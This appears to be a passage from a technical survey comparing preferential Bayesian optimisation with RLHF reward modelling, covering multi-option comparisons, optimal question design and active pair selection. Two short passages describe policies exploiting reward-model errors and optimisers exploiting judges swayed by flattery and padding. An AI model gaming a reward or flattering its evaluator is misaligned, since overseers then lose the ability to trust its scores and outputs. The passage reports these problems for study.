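Images are much quicker to compare than gaits, so a designer can show several at once. Rajagopalan, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization*, showed people four images per round for 50 rounds. The person had a target image in mind that a written prompt could not reproduce, and picked whichever of the four came closest. The probability of picking option w from the set is

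exp(f(w)) / Σ exp(f(j)),

where the sum runs over all the options shown. With two options this is the Bradley-Terry model. If the occupant of the room could try all three temperatures together, they would pick A 66.5% of the time, B 24.5% and C 9.0%.

The researchers knew the target, so they could measure how close the final image came to it. They also gave human choices to an existing method, which adjusts the random noise from which the image develops. That method stopped improving after about 30 rounds, while theirs kept improving to the end. It searched a much smaller space of changes to the image, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of showing four images.

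*Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* compares six interfaces for collecting feedback on text summaries and on the colours of images, in an experiment with 360 people who each used one interface. The researchers recommend asking people to rank several options at once and mark how far apart they are. Of the nine optimisation methods they list, one allows for a person who finds two options equally good, and none allows for a person who hasn't yet formed a preference. Visual design tools by Koyama and colleagues go beyond ranking by letting the user explore a continuous range of options in a single question.

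More options per question can also make the task harder. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten specialists each taught a simulated robot by comparing its movements, spending 21 minutes comparing pairs and 21 minutes comparing groups. They rated the pairwise tool easier to use, though ten people are too few for statistical significance.

The choice of pair also affects how much effort it takes to answer. *CRED* (2026) presents a method for choosing which two robot movements to show. In a test with six questions per task, 25 people compared it with two other methods. They reported a median mental workload of 1.83 with the new method, compared with 2.33 and 2.67 for the others, and found its questions easier to answer. Regret doesn't include this effort, because it measures the quality of the options and not the difficulty of the question.

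### From a person's utility to a reward model

Comparisons are also central to training language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two responses to the same prompt. A neural network called a reward model learns from these comparisons to give each response a score r. The language model, called the policy, then learns to write responses with high scores.

Developers commonly train the reward model by minimising the sum of

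−ln μ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

over all the comparisons, where μ is the logistic function. This is the loss that fitted the utility function earlier, with a neural network in place of the kernel. If the chosen response scores 2 higher than the rejected one, the comparison adds 0.13 to the loss. If it scores 2 lower, it adds 2.13.

An RLHF developer, however, usually collects comparisons in large batches from many raters, so the fitted reward combines their preferences and has the pooling problems described earlier. Preferential Bayesian optimisation collects them from one person at a time and uses each answer to choose the next comparison. Its model of the person's preferences also needs to be accurate only near the best option, whereas a reward model has to score any response the policy produces to any prompt.

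Training a policy against the reward model adds a further risk, because the policy can learn to exploit the model's mistakes. In an image-generation example from Rajagopalan and colleagues, two methods that maximised a learned beauty score reached about 7.7, compared with 6.7 for the images people had guided. But the two methods' images were very poor, and a different reward model gave them much lower scores than the others. In a search by duels, a person looks at each new candidate, so an option with a falsely high estimate soon loses. A policy trained against a fixed reward model is not corrected in this way until someone collects new comparisons.

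### Choosing which responses to compare

Since human comparisons are expensive, several groups have tried to choose them more carefully. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, do so before collecting any answers. They assume that utility is linear in d features of a response, and they look for the mix of questions that teaches most about all the features. If π(i) is the share of the budget spent on question i, they maximise

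log det Σ π(i) A_i A_iᵀ,

where the matrix A_i holds the features of the responses to question i or, for comparisons, the differences between them.

Their example shows why this helps. Suppose 999 of 1,000 questions teach the same thing and only one provides information about a certain feature. Uniform random sampling asks that question a thousandth of the time, while the optimal design asks it half the time. In general, the optimal design's squared prediction error after n questions is at most proportional to d²/n, where d is the number of features. The same argument gives a bound proportional to dL/n for uniform sampling over L possible questions, which is about 330 times larger when d = 3 and L = 1,000.

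Real sets of prompts are rarely so lopsided, so the practical gain should be much smaller. On existing question-answering data, the method ordered responses more accurately than the baselines. As in the rounds of Kayal and colleagues, answers don't influence which questions come next. This is convenient for a company with many raters, because it can send out all the questions at once.

Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) apply the adaptive approach to RLHF in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*. A full Gaussian process becomes too slow because its computing time grows with the cube of the number of comparisons, so they use a neural reward model and apply the Laplace approximation only to its last layer, which has about 512 parameters. The language model writes several responses to each prompt. The algorithm picks the first response to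 compare using a random draw from the posterior, as in dueling Thompson sampling. It then picks a rival that is either strong or hard to predict, and a weight α sets the balance between the two.

They compared this with the usual practice of picking two responses at random, and measured how often the resulting reward model agreed with the annotator on new pairs:

| Comparisons used for training | Random pairs | Chosen pairs, worst and best α |
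|---|---|---|
| 1,400 (average of three runs) | 56.1% | 57.7% to 59.7% |
| 3,500 (one run) | 54.9% | 58.7% to 63.5% |

Active choice was better at every setting of α, but all the figures are low, given that random guessing would score 50%. The language model had only 70 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. The best α was 0.5 with the smaller budget and 1 with the larger, and a developer would not know in advance which to use.

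The table doesn't show how many labels are saved by choosing the pairs, because both methods had the same budget. Chance must account for a good part of the differences, since the reward model trained on random pairs got slightly worse when it had two and a half times as much data. The better result from 1,400 chosen pairs than from 3,500 random ones is therefore only weak evidence of a saving of at least 60%.

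The computing advantage matters little for an ordinary search with one person. In a test with a simulated function of ten inputs, the Gaussian process ran out of memory only after 650 comparisons, and a person adjusting a thermostat would answer far fewer.

### When a model answers instead of a person

PairRM, a reward model that other researchers had already trained on preference data, answered this method's questions in place of people. Cercola and colleagues leave tests with human raters to future work. Models now often take this role. A model can answer thousands of questions, so the fifty-duel limit no longer applies. Comparisons may also no longer save time over scores, because a model can usually produce a score just as quickly.

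The search also finds a different optimum, because it maximises the utility of whoever answers. Rajagopalan and colleagues show this by keeping their optimiser the same and changing the source of the answers:

| Source of the answers | Saw the target? | Similarity to the target (higher is better) | Visual difference from the target (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Yes | 0.936 | 0.550 |
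| Automatic similarity measure | Yes | 0.925 | 0.648 |
| Automatic difference measure | Yes | 0.911 | 0.592 |
| Reward model for beauty | No | 0.884 | 0.642 |
| Reward model for general preference | No | 0.879 | 0.647 |

The reward models came less close because they had no information about the image this person wanted. A better reward model would have the same problem, since training on everybody's choices can teach it what people tend to like but not what a particular person likes.

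More surprisingly, people did better than each automatic measure on that measure's own scale. Rajagopalan and colleagues suggest that people switch their attention between the overall scene and small details during the search. If so, the people were not maximising one fixed utility, and this helped the search. The lead in similarity is small, though. An idealised method that used the target directly reached a visual difference of 0.196, and even the human-guided images were far from that.

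A model's biases are also more dangerous in a search than in a single judgement. Flattery and extra words could sway the judges in Tripathi and colleagues' study. An optimiser that relies on such judges will find and keep that kind of wording, and repeating the comparisons won't reveal the error. People could do the final check. For example, a model might compare thousands of prompts, and a few dozen human comparisons between the winner and the current prompt would then test whether people prefer the winner too.
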